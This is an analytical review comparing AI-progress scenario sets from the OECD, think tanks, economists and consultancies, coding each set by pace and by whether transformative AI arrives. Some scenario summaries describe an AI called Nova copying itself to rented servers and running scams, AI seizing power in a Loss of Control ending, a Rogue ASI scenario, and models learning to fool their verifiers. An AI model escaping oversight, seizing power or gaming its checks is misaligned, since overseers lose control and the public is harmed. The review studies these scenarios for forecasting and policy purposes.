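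The authors neither weight nor rank the scenarios, but they asked nine specialists in computer science and robotics what they expected by 2030, and the answers fell in the range of Progress Slows and Progress Continues. All nine thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. Some included the fast scenario or even superintelligence, some included a stall, and some doubted that AI would match people even in the following decades. A reader who wants weights could reasonably put most of the weight on the middle two scenarios, but these are the views of only nine people, who had little confidence in their own predictions.

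### The version in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, brought the scenarios to a much larger audience. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit commissioned the report series to review the science of advanced AI, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisory panel. The OECD worked with the writing team to include the four scenarios, which fill two pages of the chapter on AI capabilities by 2030.

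The shorter version keeps the names, horizon year and historical parallels, but leaves out the indicator scores, the variants and the arguments for and against each scenario. It adds comparisons with workers, in which AI resembles a useful assistant if progress slows, an expert collaborator if it continues, and a remote worker of human ability if it accelerates.

Bengio and colleagues' shorter version changes the stall scenario in two ways. It lists four alternative causes: no major algorithmic breakthroughs, diminishing returns, limits on computing or other inputs, and a drop in investment. In the OECD original, the lack of breakthroughs has to accompany one of the others, so the shorter version makes a stall look easier to reach. It also omits public caution and government policy as causes, which is odd in a document for policymakers.

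Bengio and colleagues report little expert consensus on which path is most likely. In the same chapter, they cite a pilot survey about whether six years of AI progress could soon be compressed into two. Forecasters who specialise in AI gave this a median probability of 20%, and skilled generalists gave it 8%. The chapter has no such figure for a plateau. It projects that AI will complete software tasks of several days by 2030. This sounds more modest than the OECD's projection because it counts tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The OECD paper estimates that such tasks are five to ten times shorter than those AI completes half the time.

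Before 2026 the series treated the pace of progress more loosely. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes experts as disagreeing over whether capabilities will advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. They disagreed mainly about whether scaling up existing methods would be enough or whether AI needed new breakthroughs. The report does not describe the three speeds further or give a horizon year, and none of them is a stall. The full first edition of January 2025 outlined trajectories of rapid progress, according to its successor, and Bengio's foreword describes the 2026 scenarios as "more specific".

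The two publications are not independent evidence that experts take a stall seriously. Seven of the nine people Hobbs and colleagues interviewed also worked on the Safety Report, Bengio as its chair and six as senior advisers, and its writers commented on the OECD paper. The two versions therefore count as one set.

### Coding the thresholds

AI reaches neither threshold in the Progress Stalls or Progress Slows scenario. In both, it depends on people to define its tasks and check important results, and is poor at learning new skills.

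Progress Continues is a closer case, but it probably passes the broad threshold because its AI reliably completes month-long professional projects. Although none of its scores reaches level 5, which is roughly human, that level requires every aspect of an ability, sometimes at an expert's standard. A system could fall short of that and still do most office work better than a typical employee. The scenario does not pass the strict threshold, because its AI still solves problems notably less well outside purely digital settings.

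Progress Accelerates clearly passes the broad threshold and probably the strict one. The OECD describes the scenario's AI as outclassing experts in almost all forms of reasoning, but says only that it matches or surpasses humans in cognitive tasks generally, which leaves open whether it beats experts at those. The Superintelligence variant clearly passes the strict threshold. The shorter version omits the phrase about outclassing experts, so from that text alone it would be unclear whether Progress Accelerates passes the strict threshold. The OECD's definition of AGI doesn't help classify the scenario because it includes physical skills that neither threshold requires.

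| Set | Publisher | Date | Horizon year | Branches present | Transformative AI by the horizon | Stated cause of any stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (shortened in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*) | OECD | February 2026 | 2030 | Stall (Progress Stalls), slowdown (Progress Slows), continuation (Progress Continues), acceleration (Progress Accelerates) | Broad threshold: Progress Accelerates, probably Progress Continues. Strict threshold: probably Progress Accelerates, clearly its Superintelligence variant | Diminishing returns from larger models and reasoning training, limits on computing or data, or falling investment, together with no major new method; also public caution or policy |

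## Think-tank scenarios since 2023

The scenarios in Hobbs and colleagues' OECD paper vary only the pace of AI progress. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), which the Centre for Future Generations published seven months earlier, also varies how many companies or governments develop the most advanced systems. Its five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, start in mid-2025 and have two endings each.

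Think tanks use the word "plateau" differently. The German appliedAI Institute uses it for AI that barely improves. The Centre and a Canadian think tank each describe a plateau that AI reaches after improving a good deal.

### Choosing the variables

The Centre for Future Generations worked on its scenario set from August 2024 to April 2025. Its first list of 25 variables included several familiar explanations for a stall in AI progress, such as a shortage of good training data, a world recession that cuts off funding, and scarce chips. The Centre left all of these out of the nine variables it combined. It classed them as "upstream" because it thought they mattered mainly by affecting one of the nine, whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold.

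This was a sensible way to shorten the list, but a "no" on that variable covers everything from a complete halt to steady progress at the 2025 pace, so no combination represents a stall specifically. The writers had to decide how slow progress would be in the slow scenarios when they drafted the stories.

Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government helped the Centre revise its drafts. The Centre excluded people with direct ties to industry. The team had assumed that a state-backed race between the United States and China would end in war. Reviewers described a long armed stand-off as another possibility, and Arms Race now has both endings. The Centre also rewrote an ending of Take-off after Chinese developers such as DeepSeek released strong models that anyone could download.

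The Centre for Future Generations includes slow progress among its scenarios because it thinks progress could level off if computing power, data, algorithms, capital or system design reached a limit. It also treats the link between scale and ability as an observed pattern that need not last. It estimates that the computing power used in training had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while better algorithms made training about three times as efficient each year, for a combined gain of 12- to 15-fold a year.

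### What stops progress in the Plateau

In the Plateau scenario, three of these supports fail at about the same time. The first is data. Developers have used up the high-quality text on the internet, and generating artificial training data proves expensive and ineffective.

Training by trial and error also has problems. A model practises a task while software called a verifier marks its attempts, for example by checking a calculation or confirming that an online order went through correctly. Each field needs its own verifiers, and models often learn to fool them without mastering the task. When companies have coding agents write the verifiers, those verifiers are often even easier to fool.

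Investors then stop funding ever-larger training runs because a trade war between the United States and China has made data centres more expensive, a recession looms, and AI has not transformed the economy as quickly as its promoters promised.

Progress slows gradually. In mid-2026 companies still train models with more than a hundred times the computing power used for GPT-4, because they financed the data centres before the downturn. By late 2026 capabilities have largely levelled off. In early 2027 FrontierAI, the fictional market leader, bets on one last training run with five times the computing power of any public model.

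AI is still useful at this point in the scenario. Accountants have relied on agents to reconcile financial statements since late 2025, and by mid-2026 software teams routinely use coding agents. Compressed models run on phones and laptops without an internet connection. Early in the scenario, however, the best models still produce false statements, such as that bowling balls float. General-purpose agents also plan poorly, work slowly and end up on irrelevant web pages.

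The two endings differ in whether FrontierAI's bet succeeds. In A Bright Winter, the new agent is only modestly more reliable. AI shares plunge and many start-ups fold. Nobody trains another large model in 2028, so AI's ability to do AI research stops improving. The public loses much less than investors do. Coding assistants, research tools and digital companions each have tens of millions of users, doctors learn to cross-check AI diagnoses, and by 2029 AI is an ordinary tool.

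In Decentralised Mayhem, which makes up half of the Plateau scenario, the bet leads to a breakthrough, and FrontierAI's system works reliably for much longer stretches. Four months later, a company called OmniAI releases a comparable model for anyone to download. By December 2027 outsiders have removed its safeguards without making it less capable, and criminals use the altered versions for mass hacking. The United States, the European Union and China ban the open publication of large models, but nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

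A Bright Winter is a slowdown with a halt in 2028, and its AI falls short of both thresholds. Decentralised Mayhem can more tentatively be classed as a slowdown, because cyberattacks and slower development sharply curb progress after the jump. Its AI may or may not do most office work as well as a typical person. Neither ending is a stall as defined here, because AI in 2029 is clearly more capable than it was in April 2025, when the Centre stopped updating its material.

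The set includes no scenario in which AI stopped improving in 2025. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* argues that even then "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because wide adoption of existing AI could already change work and culture. This is a reason to expect disruption from a stall, so a stall scenario would be worth writing.

### Arrival and pace in the other four scenarios

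The table gives the most advanced AI in each of the other scenarios.

| Scenario | Pace | Most advanced AI, and when | Endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big AI | Agents speed up AI research by half by early 2026; growth in model size slows around 2027 | Handles projects of several weeks with little supervision by mid-2027 | The Agent Economy (2029): agents do about 40% of American cognitive work. Silicon Blackmail (2029): three companies can make governments back down |
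| Diplomacy | Fast until an AI escapes in late 2027, then slower for a time | Better than human programmers in early 2029; superhuman in one ending, on a par with specialised scientists in the other | Licensed Utopia (2032): a treaty licenses advanced AI. Unstable Pause (2031): safety research lags behind and restrictions loosen |
| Arms Race | Secret state-backed projects accelerate progress from 2026 | Writes most software by mid-2028 | Hot War (2028): China and the United States fight over Taiwan. Multipolar World (2029): a truce under outside inspection |
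| Take-off | AI triples the pace of research in 2027 and nearly automates it by summer 2028 | Could replace almost any remote knowledge worker in November 2028; superintelligent in early 2029 | The Cognitive Revolution (2032): prosperity under AI stewardship. Loss of Control (2032): AI systems seize power |

The Centre also estimated how AI would score each year on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research tasks. The best score in 2024 was 0.75, where 1 matches a strong reference solution. Scores rise by roughly 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the gradual scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in the fast ones. The Centre derived these figures from the scenario stories, so they are not separate evidence about how fast AI will improve, and it regards only the comparison between scenarios as informative.

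Take-off is the only scenario in which both endings clearly pass the strict threshold, but its arrival is hard to date. At the end of 2027, FrontierAI releases a downloadable agent and claims that it is AGI, and experts disagree. The company's internal system is already five months ahead, so an arrival date based on public products will be later than one based on internal systems.

In the Diplomacy scenario, FrontierAI releases an agent called Nova in September 2027. Nova copies itself to rented servers and makes about $140,000 from scams and theft before the authorities shut it down. The American president asks companies to pause new releases, and development resumes in mid-2028. In 2029 the United States and China agree to keep their companies from releasing more capable models, but both continue developing them internally. The public therefore sees something like a plateau while the best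 AI keeps improving.

AI in Licensed Utopia probably meets the strict threshold by 2032, since researchers believe they can control AI at superhuman levels and licensed companies build systems far beyond those of 2029. Unstable Pause ends in mid-2031 with AI whose research intuition equals that of specialised scientists in most fields. That AI meets the broad threshold but does not clearly meet the strict one.

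Arms Race describes weapons more than office work, so it is unclear whether it meets either threshold. The Chinese leadership sees projections that the United States could have superhuman AI before 2029, but Hot War ends in 2028. Big AI probably meets the broad threshold in The Agent Economy, where agents do legal research, financial modelling and strategic planning well enough for most firms. People still supervise the agents, and nothing suggests that the agents outperform experts at nearly everything.

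The scenarios also end in different years. The slow ones stop in 2029, but Diplomacy and Take-off run into the early 2030s. Readers can compare A Bright Winter with Take-off in 2029, but not see whether the winter lasts until 2032. It may end sooner, since investors are already returning in 2028.

### Three speeds, with probabilities

The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* is an online outlook for European decision-makers, last updated on 6 August 2026. Its three "projections" run from 2026 to 2029 and differ only in the speed of technical progress. Adoption, policy and public reactions follow from that speed. Unlike the Government Office for Science, the OECD and the Centre, the Institute assigns probabilities to its projections, with 5% for Plateau, 50% for Continued Pace and 45% for Accelerated Pace.

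In the Plateau scenario, models become cheaper, faster and somewhat more reliable but gain little in ability, because existing designs and training methods yield diminishing returns or hit unforeseen bottlenecks. In Continued Pace, models improve steadily and agents complete multi-step tasks under moderate supervision. In Accelerated Pace, AI contributes to AI research, each advance speeds up the next, and agents can run complex projects mostly on their own.

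The Institute describes the effects in ten fields, among them healthcare:

- Under Plateau, software pre-screens scans for radiologists, and doctors spend much less time on documentation.
- Under Continued Pace, AI is a standard tool in every specialty. It catches conditions that doctors might miss, and drug discovery takes much less time.
- Under Accelerated Pace, AI diagnoses better than human specialists, and doctors mainly coordinate care. Healthcare changes more in three years than in the previous thirty.

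All three versions assume that hospitals keep up with the technology, whereas in the British Slow Burn scenario they do not. The Institute acknowledges an "execution gap" between what AI can do and what organisations achieve with it, but treats it as background in all three projections.

Plateau is a stall branch, because AI improves only marginally on the models of 2026. The Institute claims that its three projections are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, but a slowdown does not clearly fit any of them. The specialists whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed expected progress somewhere between a slowdown and a continuation, so this gap affects a range of outcomes that informed people consider likely. The gap also makes the probabilities hard to interpret. If Plateau's 5% includes slowdowns, it is remarkably low, and if the 50% for "continued" includes them, that projection covers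 some disappointing futures.

The Institute bases its estimates partly on test scores. It suggests that one sign of a plateau would be AI stuck below 50% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles. The best score it reports is 84.6%. This rules out a plateau that began before AI reached 50%, but it is little evidence about whether one might begin next year, when scores could stay at 85%. To detect a later plateau, the Institute would have to watch whether scores are still rising on tests that leave room for improvement.

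The Centre's Plateau scenario assumed that agents operating a computer would still struggle in 2026. The Institute reports that on OSWorld, a test of everyday tasks in ordinary software, the best AI scores 73% and people score 72%. It cautions that performance in a clean test may not carry over to a real office, but the scenario already looks too pessimistic on this point. A shortage of data or money could still stop progress later, after AI has become more capable.

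The low probability of a plateau also affects the Institute's advice. Of the 33 measures it recommends, it considers 20 worthwhile at any speed, and reserves eight for the two faster projections and five for Accelerated Pace alone. None is specific to a plateau. A government worried about a plateau might, for example, delay some spending on data centres until it knew whether better models were coming. The Institute instead lists a major expansion of European computing capacity among the measures for the two faster projections, to which it gives a combined probability of 95%.

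Accelerated Pace probably meets the broad threshold, because its agents work independently across many kinds of tasks and the Institute asks what schools should teach if AI does most cognitive work. It is unclear whether the scenario meets the strict threshold. The Institute calls very powerful systems "possible" within the period, so its 45% is the probability of a pace of progress, not of transformative AI by 2029.

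### Security scenarios that vary the arrival

National security planners have reason to concentrate on scenarios in which AI advances fastest, because those could do the most damage. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop in Ottawa for about 30 people, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the resulting report by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, appeared in 2026.

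The set varies whether advanced AI arrives. It has five speeds, each defined by what AI can do in 2030:

- **Stall:** AI is barely more capable than at the start.
- **Plateau:** AI is somewhat more capable, but progress has slowed considerably. This is a slowdown branch in the terms used here.
- **Fast:** AI has advanced greatly and may go on to surpass people in every cognitive ability in later years or decades.
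- **Accelerating:** AI has reached AGI, matching or exceeding people in most or all cognitive abilities.
- **Exponential:** AI is superintelligent, far beyond people in most or all of them.

The other two variables are whether people can control AI reliably (yes or no) and whether one, two or many actors lead the field. That gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, of which the workshop used five. In AI Stall, progress has nearly stopped, and in Precarious Precipice, AI is advanced but short of AGI. The other three have artificial superintelligence (ASI). Two or more actors control it in Hypercompetition, one does in Hyperpower, and nobody does in Rogue ASI.

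Superintelligence therefore arrives by 2030 in one of the five speeds but three of the five scenarios. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they favoured extreme futures as "more challenging and typically more neglected". They left out AGI because they regard it as "a highly transitory and unstable state". Once an AI can do an expert's work, its owner could run many copies day and night at high speed, and superintelligence might follow almost at once.

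This argument depends on how quickly the copies can produce better AI, and limited computing power, the time experiments take, or policy could slow that down. In Take-off, which also depicts automated research, more than a year separates FrontierAI's claim to AGI from the first superintelligent agents. Even in a gap of that length, a security service would face human-level AI that spies, hackers and armies could use. The workshop had no scenario for that period.

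The workshop also treated Plateau and Fast as nearly interchangeable, because people living through a plateau could not rule out a breakthrough that would end it. But a breakthrough could end a stall too, and the workshop gave the stall its own scenario. Officials can therefore test their plans against AI that barely improves or AI that may be one discovery away from superintelligence, but not against anything in between. Precarious Precipice could also arise if governments banned AGI worldwide. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think this version would be hard to maintain but more stable than one caused by technical obstacles.

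The scenario set includes AI Stall "to set the lower bounds of possibilities" and to isolate the effects of people adopting AI that hardly changes, but describes it as highly unrealistic given recent trends. In this scenario, companies in most countries catch up with the best models, competition makes AI cheap, and anyone with a phone can use it. Productivity rises, and the resulting tax revenue pays for retraining. Misuse still grows, because hackers and would-be bioterrorists adopt AI faster than the people defending against them. The scenario is useful for a security service because much of the danger comes from the spread of existing AI, which a halt in progress would not remove.

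The cause of the stall is unclear. The summary suggests a major cyber incident or some other global catastrophe, but in the scenario itself several unspecified obstacles block a rapid take-off until at least 2050. Output grows and prices fall, which does not look like the aftermath of a recent catastrophe. The starting point also shifts between 2025 and 2026, which matters particularly for software because METR measured a large improvement over that period.

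AI in the scenario becomes much more reliable without becoming much more capable. This also complicates the coding, because a system reaches a level on the OECD's indicators only if it performs consistently. Some of the improvement might therefore count as progress. The scenario is still best coded as a stall, since Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately hold capability almost constant.

Precarious Precipice is a continuation, because AI improves at about the rate of 2022 to 2026. It does not meet the strict threshold. AI outperforms people at a growing share of computer work, but it is unclear from the description whether that is most of it, as the broad threshold requires. The three superintelligence scenarios meet both thresholds, including the two in which people stay in control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think people are highly unlikely to stay in control if superintelligence comes soon, but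 they included those two scenarios because some companies and policymakers are counting on that outcome.

They argue that governments should prepare for AGI or superintelligence even if the chance of either within five years were only 5%. The appliedAI Institute also puts the chance of a plateau at 5%. Their argument does not apply directly to a plateau, which would mainly cost money, while they think rogue superintelligence could end humanity. But it does mean that a low probability alone does not justify leaving a plateau out of a scenario set.

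The Canadian and European sets drew on some of the same people. The Centre for Future Generations consulted experts including Cass-Beggs, da Mota, Kokotajlo and a researcher from RAND, an American research organisation. Hobbs and his co-author Docherty also contributed. Agreement among these sets about which futures deserve attention may partly reflect the views of one circle of people.

### A question that presupposes general AI

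RAND's own 2025 scenarios concern how general AI could affect the rise and fall of nations. They are about who gains and who loses once general AI exists or is close, a question that follows the one the Canadian set leaves open. The table therefore codes RAND's set as conditional, like the Future of Life Institute's contest. This code is provisional, because a future in which a war or a treaty stopped the work before anyone completed it would still fit the question. It applies only to the premise, and the individual scenarios are left uncoded.

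| Set | Publisher | Date | Horizon year | Branches present | Transformative AI by the horizon | Stated cause of any stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Advanced AI* | Centre for Future Generations | July 2025 | 2028 to 2032, depending on the ending | Slowdown (Plateau), tentative continuation (Big AI), acceleration (Diplomacy, Arms Race, Take-off); no stall | Broad threshold: Diplomacy, Take-off, probably The Agent Economy; none in A Bright Winter; others unclear. Strict threshold: Take-off, probably Licensed Utopia; unclear in Unstable Pause and Multipolar World | No stall; A Bright Winter has a halt in 2028 after data, training methods and funding fall short |
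| *Preparing for the Age of AI* | appliedAI Institute | Updated August 2026 | 2029 | Stall (Plateau), continuation (Continued Pace), acceleration (Accelerated Pace); no slowdown | Broad threshold: probably Accelerated Pace. Strict threshold: unclear in Accelerated Pace | Diminishing returns from existing designs and training methods, or unforeseen bottlenecks |
| *AI National Security Scenarios* | CIGI, with the Privy Council Office as co-host of the workshop | 2026 (workshop in March 2025) | 2030 | Stall (AI Stall), continuation (Precarious Precipice), acceleration (Hypercompetition, Hyperpower, Rogue ASI); slowdown defined but not developed | Broad threshold: the three superintelligence scenarios; unclear in Precarious Precipice. Strict threshold: the same three | Unspecified obstacles (scenario); cyber incident or other global catastrophe (summary) |
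| Scenarios on general AI and the rise and fall of nations (provisionally a conditional set) | RAND | 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Broad threshold: presupposed by the question. Strict threshold: unclear | None identified |

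## Economic and business scenarios since 2023

RAND's scenarios are about which countries would gain from general AI. Economists and consultancies have mostly asked which workers and firms would gain, without specifying when or whether general AI will arrive. The four sets below date from 2023 to 2026. AI keeps improving in even the slowest scenario of each, including the World Economic Forum's "Stalled Progress".

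### General AI in five years, in twenty, or not in sight

In December 2023, the magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, which presents three scenarios by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. Korinek (2023) advised governments to test their tax systems and safety nets against each scenario and, because experts disagreed so sharply about AI, to hedge as investors do.

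In the business-as-usual scenario, AI raises productivity and automates various cognitive tasks, and displaced workers move into new jobs that are more productive on average. In the baseline scenario, AI gradually reaches AGI over 20 years, by about 2043. In the aggressive scenario, it reaches AGI within five years, by about 2028. Both timelines come from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's guess in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. By the end of either AGI scenario, AI can do all human work tasks. The article does not give the share of tasks AI can do under business as usual.

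Korinek thought each scenario had a better than 10% chance, so their combined probability could be little more than 30%, leaving plenty of room for other outcomes. The article mentions one, in which progress eventually reaches a plateau, but none of the scenarios develops it. Slides for a Joint Vienna Institute course, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), keep the same scenarios ten months later but change the date in the fast one to three to five years away. Counted from October 2024, that range still includes 2028.

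### What a ceiling does to wages

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how each of its scenarios would affect wages. It divides all work into tasks much smaller than those in a job description. Giving a lecture, for example, involves recalling a theory, planning the order of the slides and reading the students' faces. Tasks differ in complexity, which Korinek and Suh suggest measuring by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding up a column of numbers needs very little, and walking over rough ground needs a lot.

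People can do every task. Machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which rises exponentially, as computing power has. The tasks depend on one another, so doing more of one hardly makes up for doing less of another. When machines take over some of the work, the tasks that only people can do may become the bottleneck, and the people who do them earn more.

Let *s* be the share of tasks that machines can do, *K* the amount of capital (machines of all kinds), *L* the amount of labour and *A* a measure of productivity. For the degree of interdependence that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, output is

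*Y* = *A* / (*s*²/*K* + (1 − *s*)²/*L*)

and the wage is (*Y*/*L*)²(1 − *s*)²/*A*. Both formulas hold as long as each automated task has more capital than each human task has labour, or *K*/*s* > *L*/(1 − *s*). Past that point there are too few human-only tasks to go round. Some people have to do work that machines also do, and everybody's wage falls to *A*, which is what a unit of capital earns.

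The simulations start with *A* = 0.5, *L* = 1, *K* = 4.6 and 61% of tasks automated. The next table shows what the formulas give for those values, once with capital fixed and once with capital tripled.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage with capital of 4.6 | Wage with capital of 13.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 61% | 1.40 | 2.36 |
| 75% | 0.92 | 2.93 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 1.06 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With capital fixed, automation lowers wages from the start, because the same workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks. Output still grows by 31% from the top row to the bottom, and all the gain goes to the owners of capital. With three times the capital, wages rise until automation is well under way and then fall. In the bottom row, the amount of capital makes no difference to wages, because machines can do every task.

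Whether the economy ever reaches the bottom row depends on whether there is a limit to how complex human work can get. Korinek gives a reason for each view. Since the Industrial Revolution, people have kept moving from tasks that machines took over to harder ones, which suggests there is no limit. But the brain is a physical organ and can do only so much computing, which suggests there is one. If there is a limit, the frontier passes it in a finite time and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If there is none, some tasks always remain for people, and wages may rise forever.

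Wages keep rising only if enough tasks remain for people. With the simulations' numbers and no upper limit on task complexity, long-run wage growth is twice the rate at which the remaining human tasks are automated, as long as that rate is no more than 9% a year. Above 9%, investment can't keep up and wage growth slows. Above 18%, wages collapse even though machines never learn to do every task. The business-as-usual scenario is far below both limits, with 1% of the remaining tasks automated each year. Output and wages grow by about 2% a year, roughly as they have in rich countries over the past century.

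In the baseline AGI scenario, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete, after which output grows by 18% a year. In the aggressive AGI scenario, wages collapse after about three years.

Wages therefore collapse if human abilities are limited, but restrictions on what machines are allowed to do can protect wages. Korinek and Suh give the example of priests, judges and lawmakers, whom society might keep even when machines could do their work. Enough such jobs would keep wages growing after AGI. In their fourth scenario, a "bout of automation", AI quickly takes over many cognitive jobs, but a long tail of tasks remains human for legal, cultural or other reasons. Wages collapse at first, then start to recover around the ninth year, when the economy has built up enough capital to make labour scarce again.

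The favourable result for business as usual is fragile because it assumes that people can build more of everything except workers. If a tenth of income instead goes to something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years and labour loses its scarcity after 25, even though hard human tasks never run out. The model also assumes a competitive economy without regulations or slow-moving firms, either of which could delay AGI's effects on pay. Korinek presents the results as an illustration of possibilities, which seems right because the outcome depends so much on a tail of tasks that nobody has measured.

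### How capable AI is in business as usual

Korinek and Suh chose the 61% starting point, which covers machines of every kind, so that workers would receive 66% of income, roughly their actual share. It is not an estimate of what AI could do in 2024. But the rate of 1% a year gives a rough answer to the question the IMF article leaves open. Over 20 years, machines would take over about 18% of the work that only people could do at the start, raising the automated share from 61% to 68%. AI would still fall well short of doing most human cognitive work, so the business-as-usual scenario does not include transformative AI under either threshold.

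The speed is harder to code because the frontier advances exponentially in all the scenarios. Korinek restates them in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) and names the distribution of task complexity as the key difference. Business as usual could therefore be a world in which AI improves on trend but the remaining tasks are very hard. Judged by what AI can do at the end, however, it is clearly slower than the scenario Korinek calls the baseline. Slowdown, continuation and acceleration are reasonable tentative codes for the three.

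None of the scenarios is a stall, and the model has no obvious place for one. If automation stopped advancing, wages would stop growing too, leaving workers worse off than in business as usual. If only AI stopped, other machines might go on automating 1% of tasks a year, and wages would be much the same as in business as usual. A finance ministry that plans for business as usual has therefore covered part of what a stall would mean for wages, but not other effects, such as investors' losses on AI.

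### "Stalled Progress" at the World Economic Forum

The World Economic Forum published a new scenario set on 7 January 2026. Unlike the 2018 set, it has an axis for AI alone, which covers the "pace and scale of progress" in what AI can do and how independently it acts. Half the scenarios depict exponential progress and half incremental. The other axis is how ready workers are for AI.

The two scenarios with incremental AI progress are the Co-Pilot Economy, where workers are ready for AI, and Stalled Progress, where they are not. Both depict a slowdown in AI progress, not a halt. In Stalled Progress, the Forum writes, "AI continues to improve, but capability breakthroughs are rare and costly". The economy stalls, however. Few workers can use the tools well, firms automate routine tasks without redesigning anything, and only a handful of leading companies become noticeably more productive.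 In its advice to businesses, the Forum also mentions AI advancement speeding up or slowing down, but not stopping.

In both scenarios, the share prices of AI companies collapse in the mid-2020s because the promised productivity gains have not arrived. In the Co-Pilot Economy, funding for the most advanced AI ventures dries up. In Stalled Progress, rising computing costs, the limits of existing models and cautious regulators also hold the technology back. Hobbs and colleagues list falling investment among the causes of a complete stall, provided nobody finds a major new method. In the Forum's scenario, AI improves steadily after a similar crash, but the Forum does not explain where the improvement comes from.

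AI is the same in the Co-Pilot Economy and Stalled Progress, so comparing them shows how much difference the Forum thinks training makes. In the Co-Pilot Economy, AI tools cut the time for some tasks by as much as 80%, labour productivity grows faster than the 1.5% a year of the early 2020s, and wage gaps between middle- and high-skilled workers narrow slightly. In Stalled Progress, many displaced people end up in gig work or other less protected jobs, and wages come under pressure.

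The exponential half of the Forum's set is better coded as acceleration than as continuation, because the Forum describes breakthroughs and "breakneck speed". The word "exponential" alone would fit either code, since a steady doubling every seven months is already exponential. This coding leaves the set without a continuation scenario. In the Age of Displacement, workers are unprepared, and technology does more than half of all tasks in 2030 and nearly 90% in the most exposed sectors. In Supercharged Progress, workers oversee hundreds of "digital employees", and the world economy grows by almost 10% a year.

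Supercharged Progress and the Age of Displacement probably both pass the broad threshold. The evidence is most direct in the Age of Displacement, where machines do more than half of all tasks and so must be capable of them. AI advances at the same pace in Supercharged Progress. Neither scenario clearly passes the strict threshold. In Supercharged Progress, breakthroughs have brought AGI closer and investors worry about its risks, so AGI has evidently not arrived.

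The Forum puts technology's share of tasks in 2025 at 22%, while Korinek and Suh start from 61%. The two figures measure different things, so neither can be used to check the other.

The Forum's measure of AI capability would be of little help in telling, in 2028, which half of its scenarios the world was in. The measure is the average score of the five best models on MMMU, a test with questions about images from many subjects. That average already stood at 84.2 out of 100, so it can rise by less than 16 points however fast AI improves. Most of the other indicators, such as unemployment, profit margins and the share of businesses that deploy AI agents at scale, depend as much on how people respond to AI as on how fast it improves.

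### Deloitte's four futures for firms

*Four futures of generative AI in the enterprise*, by the consultancy Deloitte, builds its scenarios by combining how evenly growth is shared with whether organisations meet their financial and operating goals with generative AI. The scenarios run to the end of 2027, and neither of the two uncertainties is about AI's abilities. The publication is undated, but its latest source is from September 2024.

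Neither axis is about speed, and three of the four futures move at much the same pace. In Growth with Costs, advances "show little sign of slowing", early adopters pull ahead and unemployment rises. All Systems Go combines continued technical progress with benefits that most people share. In Advancement Depends on Humans, the tools improve faster than companies can absorb them. Workers instantly turn a few bullet points into presentations, and managers receive more of them than they can handle. Technical progress continues, but productivity disappoints because of how offices work. This is much like the RSA's Empathy Economy, where the technology is also better than the economy makes use of.

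The Bubble Bursts is the slowest scenario. The best AI of 2027 is more impressive than that of 2024 but not much more trustworthy. Its text, images and video look better and are improving rapidly, but it still makes things up, and the polish makes its errors harder to spot. Companies that laid off staff before the expected savings arrived are left short of people, and the technology industry pulls down the wider market.

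This Deloitte scenario closely resembles AI Disappoints, the British scenario in which errors also proved hard to fix, so it seems fair to code it the same way, as a slowdown close to a stall. Someone who considers only the models' accuracy could call it a stall. Deloitte's evidence doesn't settle which label is right, because nearly all of it concerns users. For example, only 35% of the organisations in one of its surveys were tracking the return on their investment in generative AI, and more than a third of executives in another listed lack of confidence in the results among their top three risks. These figures make a disappointing return plausible, but they are weak evidence of whether the models will improve.

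None of the four scenarios clearly reaches transformative AI. Growth with Costs comes closest. In it, generative AI has taken over software design, coding and customer service, and agents complete complex, open-ended tasks, but it is unclear whether that amounts to most cognitive work. In All Systems Go, critical thinking and imagination are still hard for AI to replicate.

### Slow, moderate and rapid as survey answers

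The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, wrote three scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 for a question in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Since the summer of 2025, LEAP has put recurring questions to AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction).

FRI's announcement of the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, summarizes slow progress as a future in which AI is a useful assisting technology but falls short of transformative impact. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), argues that the full description depicts "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". If so, the set gave the panel no future without transformative AI to choose.

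At least one passage that the post quotes supports the opposite reading, because it describes robots with modest abilities. In advanced factories, machines do specific, repetitive tasks that require precision but little adaptability, such as moving silicon wafers. This is weak evidence about cognitive work, which both thresholds measure, and FRI's phrase "assisting technology" is better evidence on that point. Slow progress is therefore best coded as a slowdown below both thresholds, with a note that the critic disagrees. It is not a stall, because FRI describes it as progress and the critic objects to how much progress it contains.

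In the rapid scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. This AI passes the broad threshold and probably the strict one. The moderate scenario falls somewhere in between, and the natural guess is that it depicts a continuation.

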